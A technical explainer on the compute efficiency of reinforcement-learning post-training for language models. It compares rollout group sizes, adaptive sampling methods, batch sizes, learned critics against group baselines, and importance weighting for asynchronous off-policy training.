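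The task may matter too, because a small model learning simple problems could reach its best performance with either group size. The two studies still conflict on one point. On hard problems, Bansal and colleagues found groups of 5 more efficient even for solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that large groups helped most on this kind of measure. Neither study compared both group sizes on the same small model with a suitable learning rate for each, which would settle the question. Until someone does, small groups are the safer choice for short runs, and the case for large groups in long runs depends on adjusting the learning rate.

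### Spending more on some prompts than on others

So far every prompt has received the same number of rollouts. Adaptive methods move rollouts away from prompts that the model always solves or always fails, since their rollout groups are usually degenerate. These methods differ in how much compute they use to identify such prompts.

The dynamic sampling in DAPO, a GRPO variant from 2025, generates complete groups for more prompts than it needs, then discards the degenerate groups. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that samples three times as many prompts as it trains on. In the running example, that would mean generating 3,072 rollouts to train on 1,024.

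Their own method, Pilot-Commit, first generates a small sample for each candidate prompt. With a training batch of 128 prompts and groups of 64, a step works as follows:

1. The software generates 16 pilot rollouts for each of 384 prompts, or 6,144 in total.
2. It keeps prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. The range leans towards hard prompts because training tends to make prompts easier, so a hard prompt is likely to become more informative and an easy one less so.
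3. It generates 48 more rollouts for each of 128 selected prompts, another 6,144.
4. It trains on all 64 rollouts for each selected prompt.

The step takes 12,288 rollouts, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for DAPO. To save time, the software runs the pilot for the next step during the current step. It also permanently removes any prompt for which all the pilot rollouts were correct. Removing these prompts reduced the rollouts per step by 23% in one experiment, with almost no change in accuracy.

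With groups of 64 or 128 rollouts, Pilot-Commit reached the target accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts than GRPO on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With groups of 16, the pilot uses half of each group, and the reduction was smaller, ranging from none to 1.4 times. DAPO needed more rollouts than GRPO in every setting, and in two of the eight settings it never reached the target.

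The methods can rank differently by time than by number of rollouts. The last column of this table is the average time per step on 64 GPUs multiplied by the number of steps the 14-billion-parameter model needed to reach 57.0%.

| Method | Rollouts per step | Time per step | Rollouts to target | Estimated time to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | 248 s | 4.10 million | 34 hours |
| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 299 s | 2.15 million | 15 hours |
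| DAPO | 24,576 | 453 s | 4.92 million | 25 hours |

DAPO used the most rollouts but reached the target accuracy before GRPO, because generation took less than half the time of a GRPO step and DAPO needed far fewer steps. These ratios probably overstate the advantage of the faster methods. In most settings, Kim and colleagues set the target at GRPO's peak accuracy, where the learning curve is nearly flat and a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in rollouts.

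Nguyen and colleagues avoid the pilot by predicting each prompt's success rate *p* before generating anything. Their method, VIP, converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar predictions, then estimates *p* from recent results on related prompts. VIP uses the estimates to choose the group sizes *G<sub>i</sub>* that minimise the total gradient variance. For RLOO, and ignoring the limits that VIP sets on group size, the problem and its solution are

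$$\min \sum_i \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{G_i-1} \;\;\text{with}\;\; \sum_i G_i = PG \quad\Rightarrow\quad G_i = 1 + k\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where *k* is whatever constant makes the group sizes add up to the budget. Suppose the model solves half of the running example's 64 prompts 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. VIP would assign about 22 rollouts to each of the easier prompts and 10 to each of the harder ones, which reduces the total variance by 13%. But it would also raise the chance of a degenerate group on a harder prompt from 44% to 60%. Minimising noise can thus take rollouts away from the prompts where successes are hardest to find.

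Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy at equal budgets, so their results don't show how many rollouts VIP saves. With an average of 8 rollouts per prompt, VIP raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO from 3.4% to 9.7% on AIME 2024. Most other scores also rose, but some fell, including one from 45% to 34%. The gains are hard to interpret because the baselines differ widely. Without VIP, the same model scored 3.4% with RLOO and 7.9% with Dr. GRPO, although the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor at a fixed group size. Chance or differences in tuning could therefore change scores by nearly as much as the reported gains.

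*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) describes VIGOR, a method that allocates rollouts over several rounds within one step. With the running example's budget, it could start with 4 rollouts for each of the 64 prompts, then generate 8 more for each of the 32 prompts with the highest reward variance, 16 more for each of the top 16 and 32 more for each of the top 8. Each round uses 256 rollouts, so the total is still 1,024, and the last 8 prompts get 60 each. But four rollouts are weak evidence of a prompt's reward variance. A prompt with a 5% success rate has an 81% chance of failing all four times in the first round, which would make its measured variance zero.

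Jiang and colleagues report that GRPO needed up to 2.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach a target accuracy in maths, and 1.49 times as many to reach its own final coding score. Their proof that VIGOR's advantage grows with every round is less convincing, because they assume that reward variance follows a Pareto distribution. That distribution has no upper limit, but the variance of a right-or-wrong reward can't exceed 0.25.

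### When a larger batch saves time

A larger batch can shorten a run even on the same hardware, because each read of the model's weights serves more rollouts. The run gets shorter only if the number of rollouts processed per second grows by a larger factor than the total number of rollouts needed.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* tested this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with groups of 8 and one update per batch. The table shows how many rollouts and hours each run needed to reach about 77% on AIME 2024 and 2025. The learning rate follows the square-root rule except in the last row. The rollout counts exclude rollouts that the trainer discarded as uninformative, but the hours include the time spent on them.

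| Prompts per batch | Rollouts per update | Updates | Rollouts used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 2,048 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

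Increasing the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts cut the time by 29%. Above 8,192, the model needed 60% more rollouts, which outweighed the faster processing. The identical rollout counts are approximate, because the researchers tested the model only at widely spaced checkpoints and counted one run as having reached the target at 76.7%.

Cheng and colleagues found batches of 16,384 useful, but they measured their budgets in millions of rollouts. A budget of 122,880 allows only seven such updates. How the batch splits into prompts and groups mattered less here. Runs with 128 groups of 8 and with 64 groups of 16 learned at about the same rate, as did two runs with batches twice as large. This is consistent with the shallow optimum that Gong and colleagues found for group size. With PPO, the policy again benefited from larger batches, but the critic's gradients stayed noisy.

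Many training runs, including DeepSeek-R1's, make several updates from each batch of rollouts. *Two Clocks* examined this case with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight updates per batch and the square-root rule. The rule keeps the average movement per rollout the same, but a larger batch covers the distance in fewer, longer steps. Long steps follow the curve of the reward less closely, so some of the movement is wasted. The number of rollouts needed to reach a given accuracy is then roughly

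$$N(B) = N_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B^*}\right)$$

where *B* is the number of rollouts per batch and *B*\* the critical batch size. As the learning rate rose tenfold, *B*\* fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. According to the formula, a batch of 4,096 should then need 1.4 times as many rollouts as a batch of 512 at the lowest learning rate and 2.4 times as many at the highest. The measured ratios were 1.4 and 2.3.

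Larger batches were more stable, however. Without the clipping rule, training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 rollouts with batches of both 512 and 4,096. With clipping, it lasted about twice as long for the smaller batch and four times as long for the larger one. *Two Clocks* therefore recommends starting with a small batch, because the model learns more from each rollout, and switching to a large one before training becomes unstable. In its experiments, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed batch size, with three-quarters of the rollouts coming from large, efficient batches.

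The setting that reaches a target fastest may not be the best one for a longer run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced the ScaleRL recipe, found that reward under a fixed recipe follows an S-shaped curve as training continues. The curve rises at some rate and then levels off at a ceiling, and the time needed to reach 77% is weak evidence of how high that ceiling is.

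### Generating, updating and scoring

Rollouts are a convenient unit for a budget, but they leave out the compute used for updates and scoring. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the total number of operations among rollouts, updates and scoring, and ask which division gives the highest reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with two rollouts per prompt, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

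For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs with rule-based rewards spent about 72% of their operations on updates. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, the share was 44%. It would be easy to read these numbers as advice to spend more on updates when the reward is cheap, but they follow almost directly from how Wilhelm and Kao count operations. They count a LoRA update as at least 85% of a full one. With the usual 2 operations per weight for generation and 6 for a full update, the update share is about

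$$\frac{0.85 \times 6}{2 + 0.85 \times 6} \approx 0.72$$

The process reward model has to read every rollout, and including its 7 billion weights gives

$$\frac{0.85 \times 6 \times 3}{2 \times (3 + 7) + 0.85 \times 6 \times 3} \approx 0.43$$

Any run that trains once on each rollout would have roughly these shares, however well it performed. Wilhelm and Kao mainly varied the size of the LoRA matrices, which changes the count only slightly, and the number of steps, which increases generation and updating together. They also compared several formulas for predicting reward from the update share. On runs left out of the fit, the most accurate formula on average was a constant, which ignores the share.

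The accuracy results don't identify a best division either. The best runs under the five reward systems scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 test problems, and chance alone could produce a difference that large. Wilhelm and Kao present their work as a way to account for operations, tested on one model family with few repeated runs, and don't claim to have found a general rule.

The accounting is still useful for comparing the methods in this section. Threefold oversampling, as in Kim and colleagues' version of DAPO, would reduce the share of operations used for updates from 75% in the running example to 50%. Pilot-Commit with groups of 64 would reduce it to 67%. The share used for scoring depends on the relative sizes of the reward model and the policy. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model would take about 37% of all operations during full training of a 3-billion-parameter policy,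 but only 5% in the running example, where the policy has 32 billion parameters.

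## When does a learned critic save more than it costs?

PPO's critic predicts the final reward from any point in a rollout, which gives every token its own baseline. It also needs no other rollouts for comparison, so the running example's 1,024 rollouts could cover 1,024 different prompts instead of 64. But the critic is another network to store, run and train, and it is often as large as the policy.

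### Credit within a rollout

The value of an unfinished rollout is the average reward the current policy would earn by continuing from that point. With a right-or-wrong reward, this is the chance of reaching a correct answer. Before the first token, it equals the success rate *p*, which the group methods estimate by averaging. It then rises after a good step and falls after a bad one. The critic is usually a copy of the language model that outputs one value estimate per token and learns by comparing these estimates with the rewards that rollouts eventually earn.

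Write *V<sub>t</sub>* for the critic's prediction just before token *t*. The one-step error δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the change in the prediction after that token. At the last token, *T*, the actual reward *r* takes the place of the next prediction:

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t \;\;(t<T), \qquad \delta_T = r - V_T$$

PPO usually combines these errors with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). A token's advantage is its own error plus all later errors, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

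$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves *r* − *V<sub>t</sub>*. At λ = 0 only the token's own error remains. The table shows the calculation for an invented four-token rollout, once with a correct ending and once with a wrong one.

| Token | Prediction before it | One-step error if correct | λ = 1, correct | λ = 0.5, correct | λ = 1, wrong | λ = 0.5, wrong |
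|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.26 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

For example, at λ = 0.5, token 2 in the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.625. With a group baseline of 0.25, Dr. GRPO would give all four tokens 0.75.

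Token 2 raised the critic's predicted chance of success from 20% to 70%. At λ = 1, its advantage is either 0.80 or −0.20, depending on what happens two tokens later. At λ = 0.5, the advantage is less noisy and is positive either way, but it relies partly on the critic's prediction, which is called bootstrapping. If the true chance after token 2 were still 20%, the critic's error of 0.50 would add 0.25 to token 2's advantage in every such rollout, and a larger batch would not remove this bias. At λ = 1, a wrong prediction only makes a poor baseline, which adds noise but no bias.

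How much noise a perfect critic would remove depends on how far the value moves during a rollout. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, derive an approximation for dialogue training. For an outcome reward, using one baseline *b* for the whole rollout instead of the exact value at each token adds about

$$\Delta = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\|s_t\|^2\,(V_t - b)^2\right]$$

to the gradient variance, where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the token's gradient. At token 4 in the example, (0.90 − 0.25)² is 0.42, while the reward's own remaining variance is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Most of that token's noise would come from the outdated baseline. In a rollout whose outcome stays uncertain until the last line, the saving would be small.

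### Why open projects dropped critics

DeepSeek-R1 reached strong reasoning performance without a critic, and according to Wei and colleagues, most open projects then dropped theirs. The projects did so to save memory and simplify their code, and because the critics' predictions were unreliable.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a critic as large as the running example's policy would need 512 GB. It would also need one forward pass to make predictions, and a forward and backward pass to learn. Together, these passes would take 8*N* operations per token, doubling the step's total.

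A critic adds proportionally less time when rollouts are long, because it processes finished text in parallel. On the eight GPUs from the earlier calculation, it would lengthen a step by about 75% with rollouts of 8,000 tokens and 32% with rollouts of 32,000. To save time overall, it would have to reduce the number of rollouts needed by more than 43% in the first case and 24% in the second.

Early critics were also poor at evaluating individual steps. To measure the true chance of success, Kazemnejad and colleagues generated 256 continuations from each step of a 7-billion-parameter model's maths solutions. The critic's estimates were inaccurate at first and gradually improved until 65% were within 0.05 of the true value. For most of the training run, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet its explained variance, the share of the variation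 in rewards that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. A critic can probably score well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which a group average also does.

Ordinary PPO can fail completely on long reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes this to starting the critic from a reward model and using a fixed λ. A reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores, so a critic that starts from one predicts higher values as the text gets longer, whatever it contains. With λ fixed at the common setting of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 positions before the end. The critic's predictions alone would then supply the training signal for nearly all of an 8,000-token rollout.

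### How critics came back

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, fixed both problems and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 60% on AIME 2024. Ordinary PPO reached 5%, and the model stopped reasoning before it answered. Their recipe first trains the critic on rollouts from a frozen policy. The critic always learns from the final reward (λ = 1), while the policy's λ depends on the rollout's length *L*:

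$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward's weight at the first token is then about e<sup>−1/α</sup> at any length, and a larger α means less bootstrapping. The score was 11% without critic pretraining, 33% when the critic learned from its own later predictions, and 45% with a fixed λ.

VAPO also beat DAPO, which has no critic and scored 50%, but the critic was not the only difference. Removing VAPO's added imitation loss on correct rollouts lowered its score by 6 points, and sampling each prompt once instead of 16 times lowered it by 5. VAPO therefore showed that a critic could work on long reasoning, but not that it could replace groups of rollouts.

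In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) used an improved critic with one rollout per prompt and outperformed Dr. GRPO with 16 on 40,300 maths problems, at the same number of rollouts per update. To find faults in critic-based training, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, where a sound method should reach nearly 100%. The usual critic can output any number, and it predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Restricting its output to that range stabilised training. They also stopped rescaling advantages to a standard size in every batch, because when the policy solves almost everything, the remaining advantages are small and mostly noise, and rescaling turns them into large updates.

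Single rollouts have a further advantage when lengths vary, because each can enter training as soon as it finishes instead of waiting for the slowest member of a group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SAO that builds on this advantage. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO for agent training. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic keeps up with the policy, and freezes the critic's attention layers, where most of its instability arose. In tasks with tools, GAE skips the text the tools return, because the policy didn't write it.

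With a 30-billion-parameter model and batches of 128 rollouts, SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same clipping rule. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%. Baseline quality seems to matter a great deal. Replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards gave 79.8% on AIME, no better than the 80.4% before reinforcement learning. The individual components are harder to judge. Training the whole critic instead of freezing its attention layers lowered the score by 6.7 points on AIME but by only 0.3 on BeyondAIME, another maths test.

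SAO also depends on extensive pretraining of the critic. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced SAO without this pretraining and found that it lagged behind GRPO early in training, on both single-turn reasoning and agent tasks. *Li²SAO* therefore starts with groups of rollouts and switches to single rollouts once the critic's predictions are good enough. After the switch, the critic helped assign credit over long tool interactions but added little on single-turn problems.

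### Giving the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can receive information that the policy never gets. A critic given the reference answer only has to predict whether the rollout will reach it. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, call this a privileged value function and show that it avoids bias at λ = 1 if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. The reference answer meets this condition, as do the other rollouts in a group and their rewards. The rollout's own test results don't, and a critic that received them could predict the reward exactly, which would make every advantage zero.

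Venkatraman and colleagues compared privileged critics, ordinary critics and group averages on a 4-billion-parameter model, with two or three runs each. The privileged critic did best in every setting. Its largest gain over the ordinary critic came on sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn and the privileged critic receives the solved grid. Without the grid, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a move was right. On a task of predicting what programs do, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. A critic that also received the other three rollouts in the group did better than both.

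Better predictions don't always produce a better policy. In maths training by Wei and colleagues, a critic given the reference answer and solution explained 97% of the variance at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without them, but the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points in validation accuracy. The two critics' predictions were nearly identical at the start of a response and diverged towards the end, after the policy had already made most of its choices. On the small problem set used by Qi and colleagues, the privileged critic sped up learning, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then fell.

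A trainer can combine a critic with a group average. Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which uses the baseline (1 − ρ) × group average + ρ × critic's prediction and chooses the ρ that makes this baseline best predict the observed rewards. A poor critic therefore gets little weight. But TETHER still requires groups, so it loses the saving from single rollouts.

### How batch size changes the comparison

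VAPO and SAO each beat critic-free training at one batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in a study that Scale AI published in November 2026. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and number of rollouts per update. GRPO mostly used 16 rollouts per prompt, while PPO used one.

Their model of the trade-off extends the formula for gradient noise given earlier. Let *c* be the alignment, meaning the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one. The expected cosine for a batch of *B* rollouts with noise scale ν is then about

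$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_B, \nabla J)\right] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of ν, but the cosine can never exceed *c*. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers both. Let *q* be the square of PPO's alignment divided by the square of GRPO's. If PPO is ahead at small batches and *q* is below 1, GRPO overtakes it at

$$B^* = \frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - q}$$

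Suppose GRPO has *c* = 1 and ν = 4,096, while PPO with a critic has *c* = 0.8 and ν = 1,024. With 1,024 rollouts, the cosine is 0.45 for GRPO and 0.57 for PPO. With 16,384 rollouts, it is 0.89 for GRPO and 0.78 for PPO. GRPO has the higher cosine above about 4,400 rollouts. If PPO relied less on its critic and had *c* = 0.95 and ν = 2,048, that threshold would rise to about 16,900.

Wei and colleagues measured alignment (*c*) and noise scale (ν) directly in the simulated running task. PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, alignment also worsened during training.

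The table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO matched or outperformed PPO. "PPO ahead" means PPO still performed better at the largest batch tested. The control tasks have a fixed number of actions, and α = 0.1 is the setting with the most bootstrapping.

| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
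| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| Runner, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| Runner, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO ahead |
| Runner, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO ahead | PPO ahead |
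| Maths, 3-billion-parameter model | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal agent, 4-billion-parameter model | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

Longer tasks generally moved the crossover to larger batches, and so did the more complex robot. But on the longest running task, the heavily bootstrapped critic lost its lead at only 256 rollouts. The maths and agent results fit the general pattern, but the two settings differ in much more than length.

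The earlier comparison *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) also found critics most useful on long control tasks. PPO clearly beat every critic-free method except on CartPole, a short balancing task. The study probably overstates the gap for language models, because its groups consisted of episodes that happened to run in parallel, not repeated attempts from the same starting point.

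### Comparing the GPU-hours

The terminal agents solve tasks by typing commands into a sandbox for up to 64 turns. The table gives their average score on two benchmarks after 200 updates. Before the updates, the average was 18.0%.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

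PPO with 128 rollouts per update and α = 0.5 matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer who needed only one run would use about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 rollouts, the scores were level and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. This roughly matches an estimate from operation counts. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in these runs, so adding a critic that needs 8*N* operations, compared with the policy's 6*N*, would increase the total by roughly a quarter.

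The small-batch saving is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Each agent result comes from a single training run, so the error estimates cover variation between repeated evaluations but not between training runs. Every run also had the same number of updates. GRPO could have made 800 updates of 128 rollouts with the same number of rollouts as 200 updates of 512, and might have reached the same score with fewer rollouts in total, but nobody tested this. With 128 rollouts in groups of 16, GRPO also trained on only eight different tasks per update, compared with 128 for PPO. Wei and colleagues checked that groups of 16 were close to the best choice for gradient accuracy in maths and control, but did not check this for agents.

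PPO's critic also received the agent tasks' grading tests and target state, which GRPO cannot use. The policies had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and each had a critic of the same size. It is not yet known whether a small critic could work for a much larger policy, which would greatly reduce the compute the critic needs.

The estimates assume efficient hardware use and exclude idle time and the cost of the processors that run the sandboxes. Sandbox costs grow with the number of rollouts, so including them would favour PPO with small batches. On this evidence, a critic is worth trying when rollouts are long and expensive and the budget allows only a few hundred rollouts per update. For short maths problems with batches of 1,000 or more, GRPO is cheaper and about as good.

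### Extra rollouts instead of a critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues avoid the critic's errors by estimating values from fresh samples. At the start of every reasoning step, their method, VinePPO, generates nine new continuations from the current policy and averages their rewards. A step's advantage is the change in this average from its start to its end. The estimate is noisy but unbiased. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values, not to train the policy directly.

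On school and competition maths, VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each update took up to twice as long as PPO's, but VinePPO matched PPO's best score with 2.8 times fewer updates and in 1.5 times less total time. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, each update took up to five times as long, but VinePPO needed 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less total time. Using nine continuations instead of one or three also reduced the total time. These results are strong evidence that accurate credit within a rollout is valuable, but weaker evidence against today's critics, because the comparison predates the fixes in VAPO and SAO.

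The method requires generating a very large number of extra tokens on long rollouts. If an 8,000-token rollout had 40 steps of 200 tokens, nine continuations from the start of each step would take about 1.5 million tokens, or 185 times the rollout's length. A trainer could measure values at fewer points, but each measurement would then cover a longer stretch of text. A model can resume a maths solution from any point using only the text so far, but a coding agent's continuation also needs a copy of the sandbox as it stood at that moment.

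## Can a model learn from rollouts produced by an older version of itself?

A model can learn from rollouts produced by an older version of itself if they aren't too old or the trainer corrects for their age. The correction that is exact in theory becomes too noisy on long rollouts, so training runs use approximations with some bias. Separately, the generation and training software can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical.

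### Where asynchronous training saves time

Synchronous training alternates between generating rollouts and updating the model, while asynchronous training does both at once on separate GPUs. The generating GPUs put finished rollouts into a buffer. The trainer takes a batch whenever enough have accumulated, and sends new weights back to the generating GPUs after each update.

Generating and training at the same time reduces idle time, but not the total work. If a single set of GPUs could alternate between the two without a pause, splitting it in two would gain nothing. In the earlier example with a few very long rollouts, a synchronous run left 69% of its generating capacity unused. An asynchronous run starts a new rollout in every free slot, so the same GPUs could in principle generate about three times as many tokens.

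Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, point out a second inefficiency in synchronous systems. These systems usually spread generation across all their GPUs, so each GPU holds only a few rollouts and generates only a few tokens each time it reads the weights. Adding more GPUs then hardly speeds up generation.

The size of the buffer limits the policy lag. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries, describes designs that generate one batch ahead, which keeps the lag to at most one update. Others queue several batches, and a few set no fixed limit. AReaL, the system built by Fu and colleagues, lets the developer choose a maximum lag η. It starts a new rollout only if

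$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where *N* is the number of rollouts started so far, including the new one, *B* the batch size and *i* the number of updates made. In the running example, with η = 4 and 10 updates made, AReaL could have started up to 15,360 rollouts. The trainer would have used 10,240 of them, leaving at most five batches in progress or waiting.

When new weights arrive, AReaL interrupts the unfinished rollouts, recomputes their KV caches and continues generating with the new weights. Compared with waiting for the longest rollout to finish, this raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Fu and colleagues prove that a rollout generated by several policies is equivalent to a sample from a single policy. That single policy gives each token the probability it had when AReaL sampled it,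 so storing one probability per token is enough to correct for the lag later.

### Reweighting old rollouts

Suppose the policy that generated the rollouts solved a prompt 25% of the time, and the current policy solves it 40% of the time. The old rollouts contain too few correct answers to represent the current policy. If the prompt has only one possible correct answer and one possible wrong answer, the trainer can fix this by weighting each correct rollout by 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 and each wrong one by 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. The weighted success rate is then 0.25 × 1.6 = 40%.

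These factors are importance weights. To apply them to the gradient, write μ for the old policy, π for the current one and *S* for the gradient of log π, as before. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r\,S = \sum_y \mu(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,r\,S = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[w\,r\,S\right], \qquad w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

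The estimate is unbiased if μ gives some probability to every output that π can produce. But *w* is a product with one factor per token, so small differences compound. If π makes each of 100 tokens 2% more likely than μ does, the weight is 1.02<sup>100</sup> ≈ 7.2.

When a few rollouts have very large weights, the others hardly count. The effective sample size measures this:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

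It equals the batch size *B* if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single rollout has all the weight. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation τ. Then log *w* is normal with variance *T*τ². Importance weights always average 1 under the old policy, and for a weight of this kind that makes the average of *w*² equal to exp(*T*τ²). The effective share of a large batch is therefore

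$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{B} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-T\tau^2}$$

With τ = 0.02, a typical change would move a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51. The effective share is e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 67%, for rollouts of 1,000 tokens, but only e<sup>−3.2</sup>, or 4%, for rollouts of 8,000. At 8,000 tokens, the running example's 1,024 rollouts would give an effective sample of about 42. At 32,000 tokens, one rollout would carry most of the weight in almost any batch.

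A τ of 0.02 is realistic. vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026) reports an average difference of about 0.028 between the log-probabilities from its generation and training software, and calls this solid alignment. Most tokens barely change and a few change a lot, so real differences don't follow a normal distribution. The formula is therefore a better guide to how quickly the problem grows with length than to the exact effective share.

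### Limiting the weights

In practice, trainers limit the importance weights or use a weaker version of them, which reduces noise but adds bias. In the table, a token's ratio is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one.

| Method | Factor applied to a token's gradient | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | Product of all the ratios in the rollout | None, but too noisy for long rollouts |
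| Per-token weight | The token's own ratio | Treats the rest of the rollout as if the current policy had written it |
| PPO clipping | The token's ratio, or 0 if the token has already moved past a limit in the rewarded direction | Stops learning from tokens that have moved far |
| Truncation | The ratio or product, up to a maximum | Undercounts text that the current policy has come to favour |
| Masking | The ratio or product, or 0 if it is extreme | Ignores the text that has changed most |
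| GSPO | The geometric mean of the rollout's ratios, with clipping of whole rollouts | Corrects very little for long rollouts |
| CISPO | The token's ratio within fixed limits | Similar to truncation and per-token weights |

In the example with 8,000 tokens and τ = 0.02, about 2% of rollouts have a weight above 8, and together they account for 39% of the total weight. Truncating the weights at 8 raises the effective share of the batch from 4% to about 21%. However, the rollouts whose probability has increased most under the current policy then count for much less than they should.

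Per-token weights avoid the product. They adjust for how likely the current policy is to choose each token, but not for how likely it is to reach that point in the text or how it would continue from there. The resulting bias is small if the policies are similar and grows as they differ more.

PPO uses clipping for a different purpose, to stop a single batch from moving the policy too far. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. PPO doesn't limit the ratio in the other direction, so if a token with a negative advantage has become ten times more likely, its gradient is multiplied by ten.

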